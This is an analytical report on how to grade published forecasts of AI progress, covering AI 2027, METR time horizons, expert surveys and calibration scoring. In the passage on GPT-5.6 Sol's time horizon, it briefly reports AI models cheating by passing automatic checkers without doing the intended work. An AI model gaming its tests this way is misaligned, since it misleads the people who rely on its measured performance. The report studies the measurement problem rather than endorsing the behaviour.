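# Evaluating published forecasts of AI capability progress by skill, calibration and decision value

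## What a published AI forecast contains and what makes it good

An AI capability forecast is a public statement about what AI systems will be able to do by some later date, or when they will first be able to do a particular task. Many of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Others predict something narrower, such as a test score or the length of a programming job that a system can finish alone. Governments and companies read these forecasts because they have to commit money and staff years ahead. They can find out only later whether a forecast deserved their trust, and only if somebody checks it against what happened.

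Survey panels ask many researchers the same questions and publish the spread of answers. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold collect predictions from many people and combine them into one running estimate. Research institutes such as Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project build models or extend measured trends. Laboratories' forecasts come mostly from their leaders, some of whom put AGI one to four years away in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). AI systems have recently begun forecasting too, and according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

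### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest AI forecast gives a probability for an event. On the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in 2025, Sarma and colleagues report, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a handful of famous questions in mathematics) by 2040 as high as 81 percent, and another quarter put it at only 30 percent. If an AI system does solve one in 2038, the experts at 81 percent will look better, but the result won't refute those at 30 percent, because events with a 30 percent chance happen often. A single event can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent. Weather forecasters often issue a flat yes or no, and they have stricter terms for errors. The World Meteorological Organization's web guide to checking forecasts, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, defines a "miss" as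 an event that happened after a forecast of "no", and a "false alarm" as a forecast of "yes" with no event to follow.

A forecast question also needs rules for deciding whether the event happened. Settling the question by those rules once the outcome is known is called resolution. (Meteorologists use the word for the ability of forecasts to sort cases into groups with different outcomes.) The rules for the mathematics question would have to specify who checks the proof and how much human help is allowed. Such rules affect the forecast. The median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but the platform's rules set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI do. Some of the gap between Metaculus and the expert surveys therefore probably comes from the difference in questions rather than disagreement about AI.

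A forecaster can also predict a number, usually a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. AI Digest, for example, ran a survey that asked for the best scores on several benchmarks at the end of 2025. The answer may be a range or a median, which the forecaster thinks the result is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. If a forecaster gives a median of 70 percent and an 80 percent range from 55 to 85, a result of 72 is only a small error. A result of 90 falls outside the range, which should happen about one time in five if the forecaster has judged the uncertainty well. One such miss therefore proves little, though five in a row would be strong evidence that the forecaster judged it badly. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems get so close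 to full marks that people can no longer use the score to tell them apart.

A full forecast of when a capability will arrive is a probability distribution over dates, though newspapers usually report its median. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the median answer gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the same survey asked about the full automation of labour, the corresponding date was 2116. It is hard to say how much of that 69-year difference reflects a real belief that adoption will be slow and how much reflects the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking which stage a forecaster has in mind: the first existence of a capability, its use in ordinary products, or its measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on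 jobs until 2045 could both be right.

In a more recent example from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress down by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50 percent chance before 2029. If 2027 ends without such a system, the new forecast will look worse, but it won't be proven wrong, because it only said "likely". The old forecast will be unaffected because it also covers 2028. If a government forces a large slowdown, the new forecast's condition won't be met and the forecast can't be tested.

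Forecasters can also measure a trend and extend it. In AI, they most often extend the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of nearly five hours. This means the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long, regardless of how long the model itself took. To make a forecast, forecasters plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates, fit a growth rate and extend the trend to a later date. The result depends mostly on the growth rate. A five-hour horizon becomes forty hours after a year if it doubles every four months, but only about sixteen if it doubles every seven.

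Two recent assessments of AI trend forecasts reach opposite conclusions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, revisited his March 2025 projections of where the trend would lead by the end of 2026 and found them too slow. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart have run far too fast. His evidence is that the length of task AI could handle at 80 percent success in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations would predict. Both can be right, because benchmark tasks are tidier than office work. A forecaster who predicted a benchmark result is responsible only for that result, even if readers took it as a prediction about office work, unless the forecaster also offered the trend as a guide to real work.

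The last type of forecast is the written scenario, a dated story about how events might unfold. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named their scenario, *AI 2027*, after the year they considered most likely, though their medians were somewhat later. A long scenario contains dozens of claims and some will fail, so calling the whole thing a hit or a miss makes little sense. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead graded the speed of their own scenario. They found that measured progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent on preliminary data.

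### Three dates and the planning cycle

Three dates matter to a planner: the day the forecaster issues the forecast, the day the planner commits to a budget or a building, and the day the outcome becomes known. A planning cycle is the period for which an organisation fixes a budget or plan in advance, and every cycle has a date after which changing that budget or plan becomes expensive.

If a ministry had closed its 2027 budget on 31 October 2026, the most bullish forecast available from the AI Futures Project would have been Kokotajlo's 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Ten days later, the whole group forecast 2027. However good the new forecast was, it would have come too late for that budget, and the ministry might have spent most of the money before learning which forecast was more accurate.

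Revisions of this size are common. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. People had changed their minds about a question that was still unresolved. An evaluator therefore can't count a revision as a miss, even though revisions are often the only evidence available for long-range questions. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also point out that the *International AI Safety Report*, which was meant to be yearly and appeared in January 2025, needed two updates that year.

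A forecast's dates can determine whether it is useful. Doswell and Brooks (1998), in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, describe a farmer whose crops a hailstorm could ruin. Severe storm warnings generally came less than an hour ahead, too late for the farmer to do much. The farmer can still choose whether to buy hail insurance, but has to do so long before any warning. That choice depends on how often hail falls in the region, so a more accurate storm warning wouldn't change it much.

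### Consistency, quality and value

The most useful account of what makes a forecast good comes from weather services, which check their forecasts daily. The meteorologist Allan Murphy thought that forecasters and users often meant different things by "good". In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between the forecast and what happened. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision-makers get from using the forecast.

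Consistency is the only one of the three that the forecaster fully controls, as Brooks and Doswell (1996) note in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*. It is also the one that outsiders struggle to check, because the belief exists only in the forecaster's head. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), which applies Murphy's scheme to power markets, notes that nobody else can therefore assess consistency directly. There are still reasons to worry about it in AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with stakes in AI companies may gain from moving a prediction market's price, and that a thinly traded market on a distant question is easy to move.

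Forecasters can also be inconsistent more innocently, by leaving out their uncertainty. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy, who called ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency" and held that it generally also does the most damage to quality and value. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A listener can't tell from "within five years" alone whether the speaker puts the probability at 55 percent or 95 percent.

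WMO lists nine aspects of forecast quality. In an example from Brooks and Doswell, one forecaster is a degree out on each of ten days, and another is exactly right on nine days and ten degrees out on the tenth. Their average error is the same, but most users would prefer the first. Skill and calibration are the aspects that matter most for AI forecasts. Skill is the share of a simple baseline's error that a forecast removes. In Oklahoma City, the local weather office's temperature forecasts had 58 percent less error than assuming that each day would be as warm as the day before, but only 8 percent less than averaging two automated forecasts. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about three in ten of the events they call 30 percent likely will happen.

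Decision value is what a forecast gains or saves a particular user compared with what that user would have done without it. It is the form of Murphy's third kind of goodness that an evaluator can try to measure. A high-quality forecast can have little value, as in WMO's example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. The AI equivalent would be a confident prediction that a saturated benchmark will stay saturated. A low-quality forecast can also be valuable. A computer model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly on most standard measures, but it may greatly help a forecaster write the public forecast. Doswell and Brooks imagine a weather service that is always wrong, which an intelligent user would find quite valuable because they could prepare for the opposite.

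Beyond these extreme cases, Murphy claimed more generally that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that it may not even be monotonic "unless the multifaceted nature of quality is respected". This means a single score for quality can improve while value falls, because the score weights errors in one fixed way and each user weights them differently.

The calculation below compares two rain forecasters. Forecaster A's record is a made-up year of forecasts from the WMO. Forecaster B, invented for this report, predicts rain only when nearly sure of it. Suppose a user takes a precaution whenever rain is forecast, and each precaution costs 1 unit and prevents the whole loss.

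| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast rain, and it rained | 82 days | 60 days |
| Forecast rain, and it stayed dry | 38 days | 5 days |
| Forecast dry, and it rained | 23 days | 45 days |
| Forecast dry, and it stayed dry | 222 days | 255 days |
| Share of forecasts correct | 83% | 86% |
| Yearly cost if unprepared rain costs 10 | 350 | 515 |
| Yearly cost if unprepared rain costs 2 | 166 | 155 |

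B is right more often, but is much the worse forecaster for the user who loses 10 units when caught unprepared in the rain. That user would do better to ignore B and take the precaution every day of the year, for a total loss of 365 units. The user who loses only 2 units should prefer B. No single measure of accuracy could therefore rank the two forecasters correctly for both users.

Accuracy matters, but it isn't enough to make a forecast useful. Even Doswell and Brooks, who stress the gap between accuracy and value, think it unlikely that forecasts would become more valuable to most users as they became less accurate. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) adds that a forecast has more effect on decisions when it is timely, clear, and in units that mean something to the reader. Sarma and colleagues raise the harder problem that officials can't tell from a 20 percent chance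 of some event whether anything they do would change it. They would like forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how a timeline would shift under a different investment policy. Those answers are harder to check afterwards because only one of the policies is ever tried.

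## Turning a forecast into a claim that can be checked

Most published AI forecasts are too vague to score as written. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Most people can't do a lawyer's job, so even a mediocre lawyer is better than almost all humans at law. Amodei may have meant that AI would reach that level, or that it would beat good lawyers. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes him in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the announcement of its expert panel, and calls the implications of his predictions "somewhat unclear". An evaluator who waits until the end of 2027 to choose a meaning can pick the one that gives the verdict they want.

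Ideally, the forecaster writes the claim out in full before anyone knows the outcome. If the forecaster hasn't, the evaluator should do it without looking at the results, and should write two versions if the wording reasonably allows two readings. The table applies the steps to Amodei's statement in order. The right-hand column is only an example, and another evaluator might fill it in differently, but two people using the same column should reach the same verdict.

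| Step | What Amodei gave | One checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the version planners had | A statement from January 2025 | The same statement, saved with its date and context |
| 2. Name the target | "AI systems", "almost all things" | One system on public sale, doing 100 tasks from 50 desk jobs |
| 3. Fix the date | "By 2026 or 2027" | On sale by 31 December 2027 |
| 4. Set the threshold | "broadly better than almost all humans" | Judges prefer its work to a typical professional's on at least 90 tasks |
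| 5. Fix the test version and settings | Nothing | The first published task list, with equal time and tools for people and AI |
| 6. State the conditions | Nothing | None, so the claim can fail even if a government slows AI down |
| 7. Name who resolves it | Nobody | A testing organisation that sells no AI and made no forecast |
| 8. Decide what voids it | Nothing | The testers can't run at least 80 of the tasks |

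### Freezing the text, the target and the conditions

After a revision, readers usually see only the latest version of a forecast. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" was late 2029. This is the AI Futures Project's term for an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had it at November 2027. If an Automated Coder arrives in December 2027, the August forecast will be off by only a month. But a company that fixed its hiring plan in February 2026 would have seen the late-2029 forecast, so that's the one to grade when judging what the company was told.

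The evaluator should save the whole distribution as well as the median. Eli Lifland's August median for the arrival of an Automated Coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10 percent chance to dates before June 2027 and 10 percent to dates after October 2070. An arrival in late 2027 would be earlier than his median but still within his 80 percent range.

A checkable forecast has to name its target carefully, because similar milestones have similar names. Members of the AI Futures Project have forecast a superhuman coder, a slightly less demanding Automated Coder, a superhuman AI researcher, and an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Someone who calls all four "AGI" could count almost any outcome as a hit or a miss. An Automated Coder is also hard to observe, since its definition depends on what a company would prefer to do, and companies are unlikely to dismiss their engineers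 just to test this. A checkable version needs something observable, such as the share of engineering projects that a company completes without human programmers.

The evaluator also has to decide whether unreleased systems count. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models have been improving since October 2025 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The estimate rose from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times when analysts added Anthropic's latest internal models.

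The threshold in a forecast can also change. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the 80 percent time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by about six months, even if no AI system has improved. The group's own model lets growth speed up, which would make the effect smaller. The change may have been sensible, but it means that his date moved earlier partly because he lowered the threshold.

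A forecast's conditions cause the most trouble when the forecaster hasn't decided what they are. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear whether its dates described what would actually happen or what would happen if companies went as fast as was technically feasible. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, but some of its authors had explicitly assumed that they didn't. The project chose the full-speed reading for all future forecasts and edited the materials to match.

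Suppose a government holds AI development back in 2027 and no Automated Coder appears by 2030. Under the earlier materials, that result would count against the forecast, but the August wording would make the forecast untestable. An evaluator needs a dated copy of the earlier text to know this. A condition also needs to specify how large a slowdown must be to count. The group's November forecast assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and it isn't obvious whether one company pausing one training run for a month would count as substantial. A forecast may also prompt a slowdown that prevents it from coming true.

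### Choosing who resolves it and what voids it

The person who resolves a forecast needs access to the evidence. METR's report of November 2026, which led many forecasters to bring their dates forward, rests on eleven weeks that four researchers spent inside Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it said the material was proprietary and could help competitors. Only METR and Anthropic could have resolved a forecast of how much AI would speed up Anthropic's research, and METR's access depends on Anthropic's policy. A forecaster who wants outsiders to trust the result should pick a target that public data can settle, or get a written promise of access.

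The last step is to list the events that would void the forecast, so that it counts as neither a hit nor a miss. The list will likely include the benchmark being withdrawn, its tasks changing, scores saturating, a stated condition not being met, and a company refusing to share data. It has to be written in advance because every test has faults, and a forecaster who is losing has a strong reason to look for them. An evaluator should also publish the number of void questions beside the score, since ten hits out of twelve is less impressive if another fifteen questions were thrown out.

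### How the measuring instrument moves

Benchmarks can change while forecasts about them are still open. In January 2026, METR replaced the set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons with a new version, Time Horizon 1.1. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) explains that METR added tasks that take people longer and removed some flawed ones. METR had previously estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. On the new suite, horizons were recently growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months. Some of this difference is real, since newer models have improved faster than older ones did, but some may come from the change in tasks.

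Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to find out how much the tasks matter by comparing seven systems that METR had measured on both suites. If the new tasks had lengthened every horizon by the same proportion, growth rates would be unaffected, and a plot of new horizons against old ones on logarithmic scales would have a slope of 1. Costa found a slope of 1.206, so a model whose horizon was twice as long as another's on the old suite would have a horizon about 2.3 times as long on the new one.

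This affects anyone who extends a trend, because horizons that doubled every seven months on the old suite would double about every 5.8 months on the new one, for the same models and release dates. Costa's 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the new doubling time could be anywhere from 5.0 to 6.9 months. The new suite might therefore explain a good part of the apparent speed-up, or almost none. Leaving out any single system still gave a slope above 1.1, which is mildly reassuring. But Costa's method treats the old horizons as exact, and measurement error in them usually makes the estimated slope too shallow. He estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent distortion would take about 31 systems measured on both suites.

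When a benchmark's successor is a different test, converting scores between them depends on the scale used. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with different questions and more reasoning. In raw percentage points the slope was 1.312, so gaps between systems looked about a third wider on the harder exam. On a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent, the slope was 0.976 and the gaps looked about the same. On a plain logarithmic scale it was 1.984. If a forecaster predicted an MMLU score and only MMLU-Pro results are available, an evaluator could choose the conversion that gives the verdict they want. The rules should therefore specify a conversion in advance, or declare the forecast void if the old test disappears.

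These comparisons belong to a wider audit of the public evidence on AI progress up to 12 August 2026. Costa collected 62 AI systems and checked which measurements existed for each. Many forecasters want to predict capability from training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, so they need measurements of both for the same system. Only seven of the 62 had both a compute estimate and a METR 50 percent horizon. All 35 systems whose developers had released the model for download had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had horizons but only eight had compute estimates.

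Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in his collection, or 73.2 percent, came from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's tasks mismeasure some kind of ability, most of the record will contain the same error. Costa appears to have counted each system's 50 and 80 percent horizons separately, since 52 is exactly twice the 26 systems with METR horizons. Counting each system once would give 26 of 45 findings, still 58 percent. The audit is a preprint by a single author, who chose the systems partly to suit an analysis he had hoped to run, and he warns that the percentages describe only his sample. His most useful result is that few systems have both measurements, because it doesn't depend on any statistical model.

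Even a single version of a benchmark can produce several scores for one model. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. A model cheats when it passes a task's automatic checker without doing the work as intended. The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, which equals about eighteen months of progress if horizons double every four months. A forecast that is correct under one scoring rule could therefore be that far off under another.

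The software around the model also affects its score. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other companies' models. Both sides of a bet on "at least 90 percent by the end of 2026" could have claimed to win that day. Costa therefore asks forecasters to specify the exact model, surrounding software, tools, judge, computing budget and test version.

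### How wording moves the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute had a subtler problem with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), its regular survey of more than 300 experts. One question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant, but its effects are not transformative. A "moderate" scenario lies between them. The Institute first announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow scenario 28 percent.

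The question had asked the experts to predict what percentage of LEAP's own panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not to give the probability of each scenario. One expert might answer "23 percent" for rapid progress because they think it has a 23 percent chance of happening, and that the whole panel will choose "rapid" if it does and nobody will if it doesn't. The real share would then be either 100 percent or zero, but 23 percent is the average this expert expects. Another expert might give the same answer because they are certain that progress will be middling and that 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Readers therefore can't tell from the answer alone how likely an expert thinks rapid progress is.

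The Institute's scoring adds to the problem because the best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the Institute penalises the squared error, the first expert should answer 23. If it penalises the absolute error, the same expert should answer 0, since 0 is the more likely share. Few people will work that out during a long survey.

Critics raised the problem publicly in November 2025. They also objected that a scenario can be the best match of three without coming true, and that the "slow" scenario was itself ambitious, since it included household robots that could load a dishwasher. Experts who expected much less had no lower option. The Institute's staff replied that people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, whereas a vote of the panel gives a number to score against. This is a fair defence of the question, but it doesn't justify reporting the answers as probabilities,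 and the Institute agreed to change the text. *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to pick the rapid scenario. A comment there still quotes the original wording.

Even after the correction, nobody can be sure what the 23 percent measures, because at least one respondent said afterwards that he had misread the question, and others probably did too. The critics suggested asking for both the probability of each scenario and the expected vote. The Institute could then score the vote forecasts in 2030, and readers would learn from the probabilities what the experts believed.

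Shortening a forecast can also change its meaning. The panel estimated the probability that AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and the median expert's answer was 60 percent. An automatic summary under the announcement described this as AI solving a problem, which is a stronger claim. If a mathematician proves one of the conjectures by then with substantial help from AI, only the original version will be correct.

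Two careful wordings of the same question can produce different answers. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) compares two forms of question that the research group AI Impacts used when it surveyed machine learning researchers about future milestones. When the survey asked in how many years AI would have an even chance of being able to write a top forty hit, the median answer was ten. When it asked for the probability of this within ten years, the median answer was 27.5 percent, though consistent answers would have been close to 50. Across the ten milestones Levermore checked, the probability form implied later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two. An evaluator who scores only one form should therefore state which one.

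### Grading AI 2027

To grade the first year of *AI 2027*, which came out in April 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo took fifteen of its numerical predictions and calculated a "pace of progress" multiplier for each. A multiplier of 1 means the quantity changed as fast in reality as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. If a quantity doubles in six months in the story but takes nine months in reality, the multiplier is about 0.67. They averaged these multipliers to get their figure of 65 percent.

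The multiplier is attractive because it turns a set of hits and misses into a new date. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after the start. Dividing those times by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030. This calculation assumes that one speed applies to everything, and the individual results don't support that very well. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The authors expected the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent.

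The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories and averaged across those, which gave between 58 and 66 percent depending on the details. When they weighted all fifteen predictions equally, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84. The difference comes mostly from the seven predictions about computing power. If those seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would need to average only 53 percent to produce the mean of 75. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures because they were less unsure about how much computing power companies would have than about what it would buy. That reasoning is sound, and the choice made their forecast look worse, which counts in their favour. But they explained the weighting alongside the results, whereas anyone who writes a scenario could fix the weights at the start.

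The prediction about time horizons has two grades because there were two versions of it. A graph the forecasters had shared contained an error that made horizons grow too fast. METR's 80 percent horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' April 2025 model that was consistent with the story's dates. Both grades needed an adjustment for METR's change of task suite. The 1.04 figure better measures the model's quality, but 0.66 is the right grade for judging what planners were told, because they saw the graph and could not have known about the error.

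Later assessments in 2026 changed both the verdict and the method:

| Date | What the authors compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February | Averages by category | 58–66% of the predicted pace, summarised as 65% |
| February | All fifteen predictions, equally weighted | Mean 75%, median 84% |
| August | Updated list, with older predictions removed | 70–90%, with 75% used for new dates |
| November | Only the speed-up caused by AI itself | 5 months ahead of the story |

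In August the AI Futures Project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 computing predictions, several of which had been mostly on pace. It also began grading AI's contribution to research speed inside companies separately from its contribution outside them. The rise from 65 to 75 percent therefore reflects both faster progress and a different set of questions, and the project hasn't separated the two. It could have done so by grading the February list again with August data. The worst numerical miss was on public interest in AI, where the chosen survey showed no change. The forecasters wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. They may be right, but a forecast has to be graded on the measure chosen before the result was known.

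The November result comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, which put the current pace at about twice the historical one, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. If 1.7 is right, that forecast was a serious miss, in the opposite direction from the slow progress they had reported in February. But there may have been no miss if the truth is nearer the bottom of METR's range. Outsiders can't tell which, because the key evidence is redacted. Mowshowitz thought the group had moved in the right direction, but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below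 50 percent in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

The scenario's written claims are harder to grade than its numbers, and the authors graded them themselves. They had predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and Teams. They found no especially large amount of such use, but counted the prediction as correct in spirit because people were using agents more autonomously. The scenario also has China's government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026. As far as the authors could tell, this hadn't happened, and they called that part of the story more of a miss.

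Readers objected to some of the grades and raised questions that independent graders would also have had to ask. One reader pointed out that the authors had never given a number for how "frequently" companies would update their models, and had taken the word to mean retraining every day or week. One of the authors replied on the AI Futures Project's blog, agreeing with most of the reader's points but not this one, because constant retraining enters the story only in early 2027. Another reader asked for the release dates and 80 percent horizons of the story's fictional models, which anyone would need to compare them with real ones.

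A more serious criticism concerns "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The story's sudden acceleration in 2027 depends on uplift, which one reader called "pretty load bearing", and it scored far below the other categories. The authors replied that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the story's start. On this account, uplift grew at about the expected rate from a lower starting point, and expressing the shortfall as a multiplier makes it look like slow growth. The reply is reasonable, but it shows how little anyone could observe, since both the starting value and the later one are estimates by the forecasters themselves.

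In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects to the choice of measure, arguing that real work lags far behind METR's chart. He attributes the gap partly to benchmark designers' preference for tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He draws on internal data from Google and OpenAI, but uses little from Anthropic because it had released less. His evidence doesn't change the grades of 0.66 and 1.04, which concern METR's coding tasks. It does weaken the inference from those tasks to automated research, and the authors had already conceded part of this. In August they moved most of their weight from time horizons to uplift, which is harder to measure but closer to what they wanted to know. They did so partly because it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

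### Scoring the 2016 expert survey

The 2016 survey was easier to score than *AI 2027* because its respondents gave probabilities. For each of 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or writing a hit song, they estimated how many years it would be until AI had a 10, a 50 and a 90 percent chance of being able to do it. In February 2023, six and a half years later, Levermore took the median response for each task and decided himself whether AI could do the task, giving a written justification.

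The main difficulty was the word "feasible", because nobody can observe feasibility directly. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory chose to try. Levermore therefore scored forecasts for the first five and a half years and gave the laboratories an extra year, checking whether any had publicly done the task by February 2023. He recognised that this would miss private successes and feasible tasks that nobody had tried.

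He judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, was 0.19, where lower is better and answering 50 percent to everything gives 0.25. To test whether the experts had been too cautious or too bold, he multiplied the time until every forecast date by 1.5, then divided it by 1.5 instead. Both changes worsened the score, to 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling the dates among the tasks gave 0.31, which suggests that the experts had some idea of which abilities would come first.

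That is a respectable result for the experts, but it depends heavily on Levermore's verdicts about which tasks had been completed. He was 90 percent confident that the true number was between seven and fifteen. He also rounded the forecasts to the nearest probability in the survey, usually downwards, so a task with a 10 percent chance at three years and a 50 percent chance at ten was scored as a 10 percent forecast. By his count, 24 of the 32 tasks were scored at 10 percent. If a more generous judge changed one of these from "not done" to "done", its squared error would rise from 0.01 to 0.81, adding 0.025 to the average. Five such changes would raise the count to fifteen and the Brier score to about 0.31, which is worse than answering 50 percent for every task. Changing three tasks from "done" to "not done" could lower the score to about 0.11.

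Levermore published his reasons for every verdict, so a critic can change a verdict and recalculate the results. He recommended that future surveys ask what AI will have done rather than what will be feasible.

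## Scoring probabilities, ranges and dates

The simplest way to grade a list of forecasts is to count the ones that came true. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the next edition. By 2026 it had graded 69 forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent if each partial counts as half a hit.

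Those percentages are a poor measure of skill, because the forecasts came without probabilities and some were much easier than others. In 2024 the authors predicted that Nvidia's challengers would make no meaningful dent in its market position. In 2023 they predicted little progress on global AI governance beyond voluntary commitments. In 2019 they predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the highest figure they found afterwards was Waymo's 1.45 million. All three were hits, and each counts as much as their correct 2024 forecast that a major machine learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an AI system, which was much less obvious at the time. Anyone can raise a hit rate by adding forecasts that nothing much will change, as the authors acknowledge.

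A low hit rate isn't necessarily bad. Someone who makes ten forecasts, each with a 20 percent chance of coming true, should expect two hits, so three would be a decent result. Someone who makes ten forecasts at 95 percent should expect nine or ten hits, so eight would be slightly disappointing, even though hit counts alone would rank the second person far ahead.

Partial verdicts also make the hit rate depend on how they are counted. The 2025 forecasts produced two hits, five partials and three misses, which is 20 percent if partials count for nothing, 45 percent if they count half and 70 percent if they count in full. The authors do the grading themselves and advise readers to be suspicious of the partials, but a few of the hits also look generous in the full list of verdicts, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). One forecast from 2021 said that small models would match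 the best image-recognition score, 90.88 percent, with a tenth of the parameters. The authors counted it as a hit because a Google model scored 89.53 percent with about a fifth of the parameters.

They also broadened one forecast while grading it, although their published method rules out editing a forecast's wording. They had predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for inference (running trained models). The 2024 edition widened this to "acquires or builds" and graded it correct, partly because large cloud companies were designing their own chips. To their credit, they publish a reason with every verdict, and readers could not spot these cases without it.

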